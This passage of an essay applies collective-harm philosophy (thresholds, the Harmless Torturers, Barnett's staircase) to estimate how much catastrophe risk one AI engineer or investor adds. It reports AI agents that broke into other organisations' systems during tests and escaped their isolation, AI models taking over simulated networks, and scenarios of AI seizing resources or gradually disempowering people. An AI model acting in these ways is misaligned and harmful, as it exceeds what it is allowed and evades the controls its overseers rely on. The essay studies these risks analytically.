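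McMullen and Halteman use industry data to estimate the size of a threshold. An average grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one delivery by one day, then a shopper has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. That probability assumes that the shopper is equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, which Budolfson disputes.

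### Evidence from market elasticities

Economists can measure how production responds to large changes in demand. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated this response for several foods in *Compassion, by the Pound*. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik 2009) reproduces their figures from a draft. If someone gives up a pound of chicken, total production falls by an estimated 0.76 pounds. The figures are 0.74 for pork, 0.69 for veal, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. Giving up one egg reduces production by 0.91 of an egg.

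These numbers are below one mainly because other buyers respond. When one person stops buying chicken, the price falls slightly and others buy a little more. The size of the effect depends on two elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the quantity that producers supply, or buyers demand, when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring the minus sign on demand, the standard formula is

fall in production per unit given up = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

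If supply is three times as responsive as demand, the marginal effect of giving up a product is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of the amount given up, which is close to the figure for chicken. The effect for chicken falls about a quarter short because other people eat some of what the abstainer leaves. This is a partial form of replacement and has nothing to do with buffers.

The shortfall may shrink with time. Cattle take more than a year to breed and raise, so beef farmers can't adjust quickly, and estimates based on short-run responses will understate the long-run effect. McMullen and Halteman expect that effect to be nearly one-to-one, because prices eventually settle at the cost of production and a lasting fall in demand drives some producers out of the market. But they admit that long-run supply is hard to measure and that they have no accurate studies of particular industries to cite. *How much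 does consumption affect production?* also argues for a strong initial presumption of a one-to-one long-run effect, even for small individual decisions.

The estimates describe large changes in demand, so Budolfson can accept them and still insist that one purchase does nothing. Isaacs and colleagues try to link these large changes to single purchases. Suppose that Americans bought a million extra chickens in one week, spread over the whole country, and that production rose by 760,000. The effects of the successive purchases must add up to 760,000, so they average 0.76 chickens each, by the same reasoning Gibbard used for gas cheats. If the first purchase has hardly any effect, some of the later ones must have an effect greater than 0.76.

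They see little reason to expect such a difference. A million purchases come to fewer than three extra chickens per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. The effect of a purchase in one shop would have to change dramatically after two or three more sales there, or depend heavily on what people bought in thousands of distant shops.

Budolfson might say that the signal fades as it passes from shop to wholesaler to farm. Isaacs and colleagues reply that such losses would reduce the effect of many purchases in the same proportion as the effect of one. If each of two stages passed on only a tenth of the signals at random, a million purchases would produce about 10,000 extra chickens, far fewer than economists observe. A buffer that stops one purchase but lets a million through must instead block small changes until they add up to a certain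 size. Whether it blocks a particular purchase then depends on how close other people's purchases have already brought the total to that size.

Isaacs and colleagues therefore turn to what a shopper can know about the total. They suppose that her estimate of yearly American chicken consumption is centred on 9.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 10 million. However jagged the relation between consumption and production may be, she doesn't know where she is on it. They prove that her expected effect is at least

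0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 of a chicken.

Here 0.04 is the probability that total consumption falls in the most likely interval one million chickens wide. The 2 comes from their assumption that a million extra purchases never cause more than two million extra chickens. The result also requires that she can infer nothing about how production would respond from information about how many chickens people buy. They don't want readers to take 0.68 literally, but it shows how ordinary ignorance can keep one person's effect close to the large-scale average.

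This guarantee disappears if the shopper has better information. If her standard deviation were one million instead of 10 million, the probability in the formula would rise to about 0.38 and the lower bound would drop slightly below zero. Her effect could still be large, but the proof would no longer rule out a buffer that absorbs it.

### What a contributor would have to know

A contributor who appeals to a buffer needs to know where the total stands and where the threshold lies, and the distance between them must be large compared with her uncertainty about both. Richard's customer passes this test because Budolfson tells her both numbers. Suppose she still knows monthly sales to within 500, but has to guess the threshold, and her guess is centred on 18,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. If the two errors are independent, her uncertainty about the distance is

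√(500² + 2,000²) ≈ 2,060 shirts.

The threshold is now about one and a half standard deviations away, and her expected effect rises from 0.00000006 of a shirt to about a third of a shirt. So excellent sales records don't help her much if she is unsure when Richard would print more.

Suppose a customer knew neither number but had heard that Richard always printed a third more shirts than he expected to sell. She could be fairly sure that he wouldn't run out. But this buffer would not excuse her, because his print run would follow his sales, as ProdigalCo's orders do. For every extra sale he came to expect, he would print one and a third more shirts.

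Some contributors do have reason to think they are far from a threshold. Isaacs and colleagues mention a shop employee who knows her store's ordering policy and monthly sales, and who might conclude that buying one pack of chicken there is especially unlikely to affect any chickens. An AI engineer could have similar grounds for a single training run, if she knows that the run is waiting for chips and that the hour she saves won't speed it up.

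She needs to know more before she can say the same about a catastrophe. Her colleagues may use the faster code in the next run, and the chips may already be in place by then. An unsold chicken can affect a later order in the same way. She would have to know either that the hour is lost for good or how far AI development is from the point where the danger jumps, if there is such a point.

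## Harms that build up without a sharp threshold

If no single contribution ever makes a harm worse, the pivotality formula gives an expected difference of zero, however little the contributor knows about what others will do. Some philosophers think certain serious harms work this way, so that many people can together make someone much worse off even though no single act makes anyone worse off at all.

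The standard example is the Harmless Torturers, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly raises the current running through each of a thousand victims. By the end the victims are in agony, but none of them can feel the effect of any one press. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, simplifies the case to one victim and 1,000 torturers, who each add one volt to a shock that reaches 1,000 volts.

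Glover's principle of divisibility would make each torturer responsible for a thousandth of the agony. Spiekermann finds this weak, because Glover's only argument for the principle is that rejecting it has unwelcome results. Gibbard's sum looks more promising, since it implies that at least one press must add some pain. But the sum requires that pain can be measured by a number, with equally painful states getting the same number, and anyone who believes that every press is harmless has to deny that pain can be measured this way.

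### Asking the victim

Kagan tries to show, without measuring the pain, that some press must make a difference. Suppose someone asks the victim after each press whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some point. Kagan infers that at least one state must feel different from the one before. A torturer who doesn't know which press makes this difference has some chance of making that press.

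In her 2011 reply, Nefsky distinguishes two arguments here, one of which doesn't depend on the victim's answers. If no press adds any pain, there is no pain after the last press, which is absurd, so some press must add pain. This reasoning has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them leaves a single grain. Not everyone concludes that some particular grain made the difference. Nefsky objects that Kagan treats an unsolved paradox as a simple proof that boundaries can't be vague.

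The other argument treats the victim's answers as evidence of what he feels, and Nefsky asks why a change in his answers must reflect a change in his feelings. Spiekermann agrees with her and imagines a victim who reports that one voltage feels just like the previous one and isn't painful, then that the next also feels just like the one before it but is painful. He thinks both reports can be accurate. Similarly, a green patch can fade to orange through shades so close that nobody can tell neighbouring ones apart, and people still notice that the colour has changed.

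David McCarthy and Frank Arntzenius had already proposed a more careful test. The victim tries every setting as often as he likes, even infinitely often, and describes the pain each time. His descriptions at zero and full voltage will differ, so the long-run pattern of his descriptions must differ between some pair of neighbouring settings. Hedden doesn't think this settles the matter either, because the victim's descriptions might depend on tissue damage rather than pain. Even if two states feel different, neither has to be more painful, just as two different paintings can be equally beautiful.

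### Pains that nobody can tell apart

Hedden agrees with Kagan's conclusion but gives a different argument. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. A series of states that runs from comfort to agony must therefore include increases in pain, even if the victim can't tell any state from the one before it. Each state may be slightly worse than the last without the victim noticing, just as two objects can differ slightly in temperature and still give the same thermometer reading.

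This also gives Hedden an answer to Nefsky. The paradox of the heap concerns whether a state is painful at all. That may be vague, but a torturer's press can still affect how painful the state is.

Hedden challenges the possible reply that only noticeable differences matter morally by describing an animal that feels pain but can't form judgements about it. The animal can't tell any two of its pains apart, yet agony is surely worse for it than a twinge. That seems right for pain, which is bad for an animal whether or not it can compare one moment with another.

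Spiekermann is less willing to condemn a single press. His intuition is that if 999 torturers have already pressed, the last one's press is irrelevant and so not wrong. He thinks an act is wrong because of what it might do together with others. Nefsky also thinks a person can help cause a harm without making a difference to it.

### Barnett's staircase

In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett avoids relying on either the heap or the victim's reports. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers to test the principle that one drop of water more or less never changes how much a person suffers. The travellers find a staircase of 10,000 steps with a canteen on each. The first canteen holds one drop, the second holds two, and so on up to the last, which holds 10,000 drops, or a pint.

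One traveller stands on each step. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. Each of the others loses one drop, which does them no harm if the principle is true, and she gains 9,999 drops. The move should therefore reduce the total suffering. But afterwards there is still one traveller on every step, with the same amounts of water. If the travellers are all alike, the move can't have improved anything. (If they made it 10,000 times, everyone would be back where they started, after 10,000 supposed improvements.)

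Barnett's argument assumes only that total suffering falls when one person benefits substantially and nobody else is affected, which is hard to deny. It doesn't require suffering to be measurable. A companion argument is more open to objection. Suppose someone has divided 5,000 pints among the travellers in the best possible way. One could then take a drop from every canteen that isn't empty, collecting at least half a pint, and give the water to someone who needs it. The principle implies that this would improve on the best division, which is impossible. But Barnett admits that someone who thinks suffering is vague might deny that any division is best.

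The staircase shows only that some drops matter. If suffering can be measured, the 9,999 small losses must exactly cancel the one large gain, so they can't all be zero. Someone who doesn't know which drops matter is in the same position as Kagan's customer, who doesn't know which purchase triggers the next crate.

Barnett leaves open whether spreading an effect over many people reduces its moral importance. On a view he takes from Alex Voorhoeve, a person's weak claim doesn't count against someone else's strong claim if it would be wrong for her to put her own first. For example, it would be wrong for a traveller to keep one drop of water for herself if that deprived someone else of a pint, so even thousands of claims to a drop don't outweigh one claim to a pint. An engineer might likewise argue that her claim to pursue her career isn't outweighed by the claims of 8 billion people, because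 she adds only a tiny risk for each of them. She would have to show that their claims really are so weak, even though each person stands to lose their life.

### Vague words and precise facts

In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell thinks that people who believe contributions to a serious harm can be harmless are usually making one of five mistakes. One is rounding tiny chances down to zero. Another is saying that a system responds only to large changes, forgetting that enough small changes make a large one. A third is generalising from the first contribution to all the others. A single molecule of greenhouse gas would do nothing noticeable on its own, but one more might still matter when the atmosphere already holds many.

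The other two fallacies Chappell identifies concern vagueness. There may be no exact point at which a fish population stops being "healthy", but the number of fish is precise. Luck also affects whether an overfished population recovers, so nobody could know which catch was one too many. Chappell argues that this makes the tipping point unpredictable, not indeterminate.

Hedden's diagnosis is most convincing when the thing that matters can be counted, as fish can. It is less clear what to count in Nefsky's example. A committee divides a large supply of water between two poor communities with equal claims, so fairness requires a roughly equal division. A few more drops for one side don't seem to make the division less fair. Hedden replies that "exactly as fair as" works like "exactly as painful as", so a series of transfers that each leave the division exactly as fair as before can't turn a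 fair division into an unfair one. But he doesn't think it follows that some transfer must make things worse.

### When no step is better, worse or equal

Hedden used a case with infinitely many switches to show that expected value can fail when there is a threshold. His other result concerns a finite number of people and no threshold. Suppose someone finds a job in philosophy neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. An extra $100 would improve the philosophy job, but probably wouldn't make it better than the journalism job. The original jobs were therefore not exactly equal, since any improvement to one of two equal jobs would make it the better one. Philosophers call such options "on a par".

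In Hedden's version of the torture machine, each press intensifies the pain and also switches it between burning and throbbing. A slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one, so no single press makes the outcome worse, but a thousand presses make it far worse. He suggests that climate change may be similar, because a small emission leaves some people better off and others worse off, and there may be no precise way to weigh the gains against the losses.

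One decision rule, Prospectism, can still condemn a press. It considers every way of giving the outcomes numerical values that respects the clear cases, and forbids an act if some alternative does better in expectation on all of them. Suppose a torturer thinks that any number of the other n − 1, from none to all, is equally likely to press. If Oₖ is the outcome of k presses and V its value, then

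expected value of not pressing − expected value of pressing = [V(O₀) − V(Oₙ)] / n.

The values of the intermediate outcomes cancel, so they don't affect the result. It is positive because zero presses is clearly better than n. By the same reasoning, pressing is wrong in the original Harmless Torturers case, even if Hedden is mistaken about exactly equal pains.

The same cancellation works if the torturer is less uncertain. If he thinks any number of others from 400 to 599 is equally likely, it leaves a 200th of the difference between 400 and 600 presses. His uncertainty only has to cover a range wide enough that its two ends clearly differ. But if he knows exactly how many others will press, Prospectism permits him to press.

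Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival rule that would permit the act in the burning-and-throbbing case. If a person is certain that neither option will produce a better result than the other, she isn't required to choose one over the other. Hedden doesn't try to settle this dispute, and admits that it is odd to forbid an act that one knows won't make things worse.

### Broome on a Sunday drive

Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, argues that each person's greenhouse emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. He reasons that the weather is so unstable that a single Sunday drive will change when and where storms form a few decades later, and therefore who lives and who dies. Nobody can know whether the result will be good or bad, but more carbon dioxide does more harm on average. Broome measures the expected harm by the social cost of carbon, the damage that economists attribute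 to one more tonne.

Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) includes a tentative estimate from 2021 that an average American's emissions shorten people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately well.

Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, also rejects the idea that the harm rises too smoothly for one person to matter, because deaths come in whole numbers. He projects 540 million deaths over a thousand years from the emissions of his own lifetime. A person in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of those emissions:

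540 million / 2 billion ≈ 0.27 of a death.

But Cullity doubts that expected harm and the burden of avoiding it are enough to decide whether an act is wrong. Noise makes aggressive people more violent, so a noisy person has some chance of triggering an assault, but the attacker is mainly responsible for it. Governments and other people similarly share responsibility for climate deaths. Cullity therefore thinks the case against one person's emissions, considered alone, is inconclusive, and he prefers an argument based on joining others' efforts to reduce the harm.

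An engineer could similarly point to the executives and regulators whose later decisions matter more than hers. However, Cullity adds that responsibility stops mattering when the expected harm is large enough and easy enough to prevent. The engineer's average share in the stipulated case was 80,000 expected deaths. Even a thousandth of that would be about 300 times Cullity's figure for a lifetime of emissions.

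Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that Broome's reasoning would also forbid harmless acts. On Broome's view, a person who could skip one breath every two days ought to, because they would emit slightly less carbon dioxide. Staying at home also changes the weather, so it might cause a deadly storm. Neither objection seems decisive. Breathing returns carbon that plants recently took from the air, so it adds almost nothing to the long-term total. Staying at home may cause a storm or prevent one, but unlike driving, it doesn't make storms more frequent on average.

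Bakshi's doubts about the social cost of carbon are more serious. One model calculates it by adding a billion tonnes of carbon emissions and dividing the extra damage by a billion. Someone who denies that a single drive does any harm can accept this average and still deny that it applies to her. Budolfson could say the same about meat buyers, and the reply Isaacs and colleagues gave in that case also works here. A driver who can't predict the weather decades ahead has no reason to think her emissions do less harm than average.

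### Which AI harms are vague

The vagueness objection has little force when the harm is extinction, because humanity either survives or doesn't, and no series of imperceptible steps leads from one to the other. An engineer can still argue that her work has almost no chance of changing the outcome, but that argument depends on probability rather than vagueness. If only part of humanity dies, people can disagree about how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but each death is still a definite loss.

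A gradual loss of human influence is different. Suppose governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer change the direction of their societies. There may be no single decision at which people lost control, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a heap from being a heap. Chappell could reply that only the word "control" is vague, and that there are precise facts about which decisions people still make and which they could take back. But these decisions differ in importance, and handing one over may bring cheaper services or better medical care. The situation after each step could then be on a par with the one before it, even if the final situation is clearly worse than the first.

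The excuse is still weak for a large company. One company in five would be like 200 of the 1,000 torturers in Parfit's example acting together, and the victims would feel the difference. An engineer or investor has a better excuse, but only if she knows fairly precisely how far others will take the process, or accepts a rule like Schoenfield's. If people can't reverse the loss of influence after a certain point, that point is a threshold, and her chance of being pivotal matters again.

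## How AI catastrophe risk rises with capability

An engineer who speeds up a training run makes AI systems more capable. How much, if at all, her work should be expected to raise the chance of a catastrophe depends on how steeply that chance rises with capability at the present level.

Suppose that 10,000 equal contributions together raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10%. They could do so in at least four ways.

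| Shape | How the chance of catastrophe rises | What one more contribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | Steadily, from the first contribution to the last | 1 in 100,000 |
| Threshold | From zero to 10% at the 6,000th contribution | Nothing, except for the 6,000th, which adds 10 percentage points |
| Buffer | Not at all until the 8,000th, then steadily | Nothing at first, then 5 in 100,000 |
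| Saturation | Steadily until the 2,000th, then not at all | 5 in 100,000 at first, then nothing |

The average is 1 in 100,000 in every row, as Gibbard's sum requires. An engineer who did not know how many contributions came before hers would therefore expect to add that much risk whichever shape was correct. To excuse herself, she needs evidence that the curve is flat at the point where her contribution falls. Real curves may also combine these shapes, for example if a buffer holds for a while and then fails suddenly.

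### Smooth capability and uneven results

AI capability has grown fairly smoothly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Between the release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and June 2026, no new record was more than 3.2 points above the last. But the margin of error in a score is typically three to six points wide, so a small jump could go undetected.

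METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at in half of its attempts, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon so that the growth follows a roughly straight line. The curve is otherwise very steep, because a rise from 8 hours to 16 adds as many hours as all the progress before it.

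Neither measure shows how fast the danger grows. Globaia, which charts the ECI, notes that the ECI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Two equal increases in score could add very different amounts of risk.

A moderate gain in an AI model's skill can produce a sudden change in results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that an attacker takes over by completing 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never completed all 32. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

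Part of the explanation may be that small chances of failure compound over many steps. Suppose a model has a 96.3% chance of completing each step, independently of the others. It will complete all 32 steps about 30% of the time, or about 60% of the time if its chance at each step rises to 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows how an improvement of about two percentage points at each step can double the number of successful attacks.

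The change may also have been less sudden than it looks. A model that takes over the network in 10% of attempts would still have about a one in three chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6 may have been closer to success than it appeared.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from marking answers as either right or wrong, and that progress looked gradual when the scoring gave partial credit. That is a good reply about ability, but it is less reassuring about risk, because some harms are all or nothing, such as a network takeover that requires an attacker to complete all 32 steps.

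### Lines that companies draw

OpenAI assigns its models levels according to how much harm their abilities could do. As a precaution, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as the company's first release at the High level for cyberattacks. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, Critical.

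These levels mark when a model needs stronger protections before release. The danger need not jump at the same point, just as a driver who goes slightly over the speed limit breaks a rule but is only slightly more likely to crash. Still, the levels show that OpenAI's own staff expect enough extra capability to create a different kind of danger, and that ordinary progress can carry a model from one level to the next within a year.

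### When AI research speeds itself up

AI systems already help to write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this help would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another:

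return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

If the product of the three terms is below 1, progress slows down unless people keep adding resources. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so for the product to exceed 1, the middle term must be greater than 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

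Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A year or so later, after Anthropic's models had gained about 16 ECI points, its staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower. But they also think it is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

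Whether the estimated 9% falls short of the required 15% depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. The first term is 1 because Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the first term becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% a point, so the estimated 9% would be enough.

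If AI research crossed this threshold, capability would begin to grow faster and faster rather than jump immediately, and growth might slow again if researchers ran short of data or computing power. The risk could still rise sharply because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, people would have less time to put safeguards in place. Rapid progress could also take AI past other thresholds before anyone knew where they were.

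### Buffers that leak

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them on isolated computers, and rely on people to stop whatever gets through. If these defences held completely until models reached a certain level of capability, the risk would stay flat until then. The AI Security Institute's tests do not rule this out. Its simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

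But incidents in 2026 showed that isolation can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible for one of these attacks until the victim had disclosed it. The human response limited the damage, and OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its controls. None of these incidents came close to an AI catastrophe, but they show that a company can wrongly believe it has isolated its models.

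A buffer that stops only some dangerous attempts lowers the risk, but the risk still rises with capability. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts, however many there are. If better models lead to 1% more attempts, then 1% more will get through. The engineer can't use these safeguards to reduce her average share of 80,000 expected deaths, because the stipulated 10% chance of catastrophe already includes their effect. She needs a buffer that absorbs small increases completely and keeps doing so as models become more capable.

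Many experts don't expect safeguards to work that well. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to estimate 24 risks again, assuming that governments and companies adopt practical protections. The panel still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and gave five of them, including dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance. Most of the harms that the study counted as catastrophic would be far smaller than an AI catastrophe, so the figures don't show how high the risk curve is, but they suggest that it isn't flat.

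### Where more capability might add little

Further work on AI would add no risk if it stopped adding capability, or if added capability stopped adding risk. There is little sign that it has stopped adding capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that ECI scores have risen in proportion to the logarithm of computing power over many orders of magnitude, and they estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points. An investor's $1 million therefore still buys some progress when the industry is already spending $500 billion, though less than it did when the industry was small.

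Some kinds of work can improve training efficiency only up to a limit. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. Even if an engineer makes one of them use almost no computing power, training as a whole will be only about twice as efficient. Her next improvement to that process will add practically nothing until someone improves the other. This limit is a better basis for an excuse than the size of the industry, but it applies only to that particular work.

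The risk could also level off once AI systems can do a harmful task reliably. A model that takes over an undefended network every time can't become more dangerous to that network. The AI Security Institute expects such tests to become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. However, there are harder targets left. Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's other simulated attack, which involved industrial systems, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. (A company might instead argue that its capability adds no risk because its rivals already offer the same, which is a claim about replacement.)

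### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

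In her example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed public trust, surveillance has weakened democracies, and automation has put many people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust makes it hard for governments to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society in better condition might have recovered from the same attack.

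Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. An accumulative catastrophe still has a threshold, but small contributions can matter long before that point. Each disruption may slightly reduce society's ability to recover. An engineer's work might leave people less able to cope with the next crisis, yet she might conclude that it does no harm because deaths have not risen so far. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that such a loss of control has no single responsible agent or defining event, so it would be hard to trace anyone's part in it.

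One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her claim that trouble spreads quickly, but people recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, a government has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as a state funded by oil revenue has less need to listen to taxpayers.

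Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to protect people from another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. The policy would protect their incomes, but they would lose some of their political power.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that increases the risk. He argues that people will also interpret what is happening, organise against it and change its course. There is already some evidence of this. Cunningham et al. cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

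Jedlička's objection is stronger against the claim that decline is inevitable than against the claim that it is possible. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect economic pressure and AI surveillance to weaken it. Jedlička also thinks that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive, so more opposition might not reduce the risk. Unless opposition reverses every small step towards disempowerment, it only partly offsets one engineer's contribution.

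### A threshold somewhere in a thousandfold range

Suppose that a catastrophe will happen if AI capability passes a certain threshold, and that nobody knows where the threshold is. Its position is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale from the present level of capability to a thousand times that level, so every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain it. If someone raises the total by 0.01%, the chance of crossing the threshold is

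ln(1.0001) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.0001 / 6.9 ≈ 0.000014,

or about 1.4 in 100,000.

A percentage increase makes no sense on the ECI because the index has no natural zero. It would make sense for effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

The result closely fits the stipulated case. Suppose 10,000 engineers each add 0.01% of the original total, together doubling it. The chance that they cross the threshold is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%, which averages 1 in 100,000 per engineer. The first engineer's share is 1.4 in 100,000, and the last engineer's is about half that because her addition is smaller relative to the total.

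If crossing the threshold kills everyone, a chance of 1.4 in 100,000 amounts to about 116,000 expected deaths. This assumes the total would otherwise have stayed below the threshold. If others would soon cross it anyway, she may only make the catastrophe happen sooner.

The engineer needs only a rough estimate of the range. If it is a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, her chance of crossing the threshold falls only by half, to 0.7 in 100,000. If it is tenfold, her chance is 4.3 in 100,000. Safe progress also doesn't necessarily make the next step safer. If capability grows tenfold within the original thousandfold range and nothing happens, a hundredfold range remains, and another increase of 0.01% has a 2.2 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold.

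She could reduce her chance much more by learning that the threshold is far away, but she can learn this only if the distance is large compared with her uncertainty about it. Suppose she somehow knew that the threshold was at least ten times the present level of effective compute. A tenfold increase corresponds to about 15 ECI points, and the best models gain 14 points a year, so at that pace AI could reach ten times the present level in about thirteen months.

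She probably could not know even that much. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level. Less than a month later, the company decided that it had. OpenAI had defined this threshold itself and could test the model directly, yet for a time it did not know whether the model had reached it. No one has defined a threshold for an AI catastrophe nearly as clearly, or has a test for it.

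The engineer may still have reasons to think that the threshold is distant or doesn't exist. If she is 90% confident that there is no threshold in the thousandfold range, her chance of crossing one falls to about 1 in 700,000, which still means more than 11,000 expected deaths.

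## Estimating what one engineer or one investor adds

An engineer can push AI capability across a hidden threshold only if capability would otherwise have stayed below it. Thousands of other people are also raising capability and will continue whether or not she joins them. As long as they do, her work mainly makes each level of capability arrive sooner.

An earlier arrival is dangerous because it leaves people less time to prepare. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI may speed up some threats more than their remedies. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

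In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, 11 experts discuss whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it. One imagines a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, or 10 years with an AGI to study. If someone would cause a disaster five years after AGI arrives, people must solve half the problem before it arrives, which takes 10 years. Each year by which someone hastens AGI would then leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved.

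The harm from speeding up AI is therefore

expected harm = time gained × risk removed by each extra year of preparation × lives at stake.

### Twenty-one minutes

Suppose the engineer is one of 10,000 equally productive technical staff and works for a year. She adds 0.01% to the labour. If each 1% rise in labour speeds up progress by 0.4%, she speeds it up by 0.004%. By the end of the year, AI development is 0.00004 of a year further on than it would have been, which is about 21 minutes. Suppose also that an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Then

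0.00004 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 3,200 expected deaths.

This figure, before any discount for replacement, is 4% of her average share of 80,000, because it counts only one year of her work and only the part of the risk that more time would remove.

### What an extra researcher contributes

The 0.4 in this calculation is an elasticity, and published estimates of it vary. Chan and colleagues average results for three areas of AI research and get 1.40, which means 1% more labour would make software improve 1.4% faster. That is surprisingly high, since researchers often duplicate one another's work. Their model leaves out computing power, and they warn that estimates like these may include gains that came from bigger computers rather than from researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technological progress in general, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence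 Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows a maximum of 1.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the share of computing power in research at about two thirds, which cuts the return to labour to a third of its earlier value. This lowers the estimate of 1.40 to 0.47 and the estimate of 0.75 to 0.25. The stipulated 0.4 lies between these results but may still be too high, because they concern only software, and AI also improves when companies build more computers. If software supplied half of all progress, 0.47 would fall to about 0.23.

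An engineer can still add to research output now even if a severe shortage of computing power limits progress later. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, with no extra computers, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computing power count equally at the start, the same formula implies that 1% more labour raises research output by about 0.5% today.

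### Whether the head start lasts

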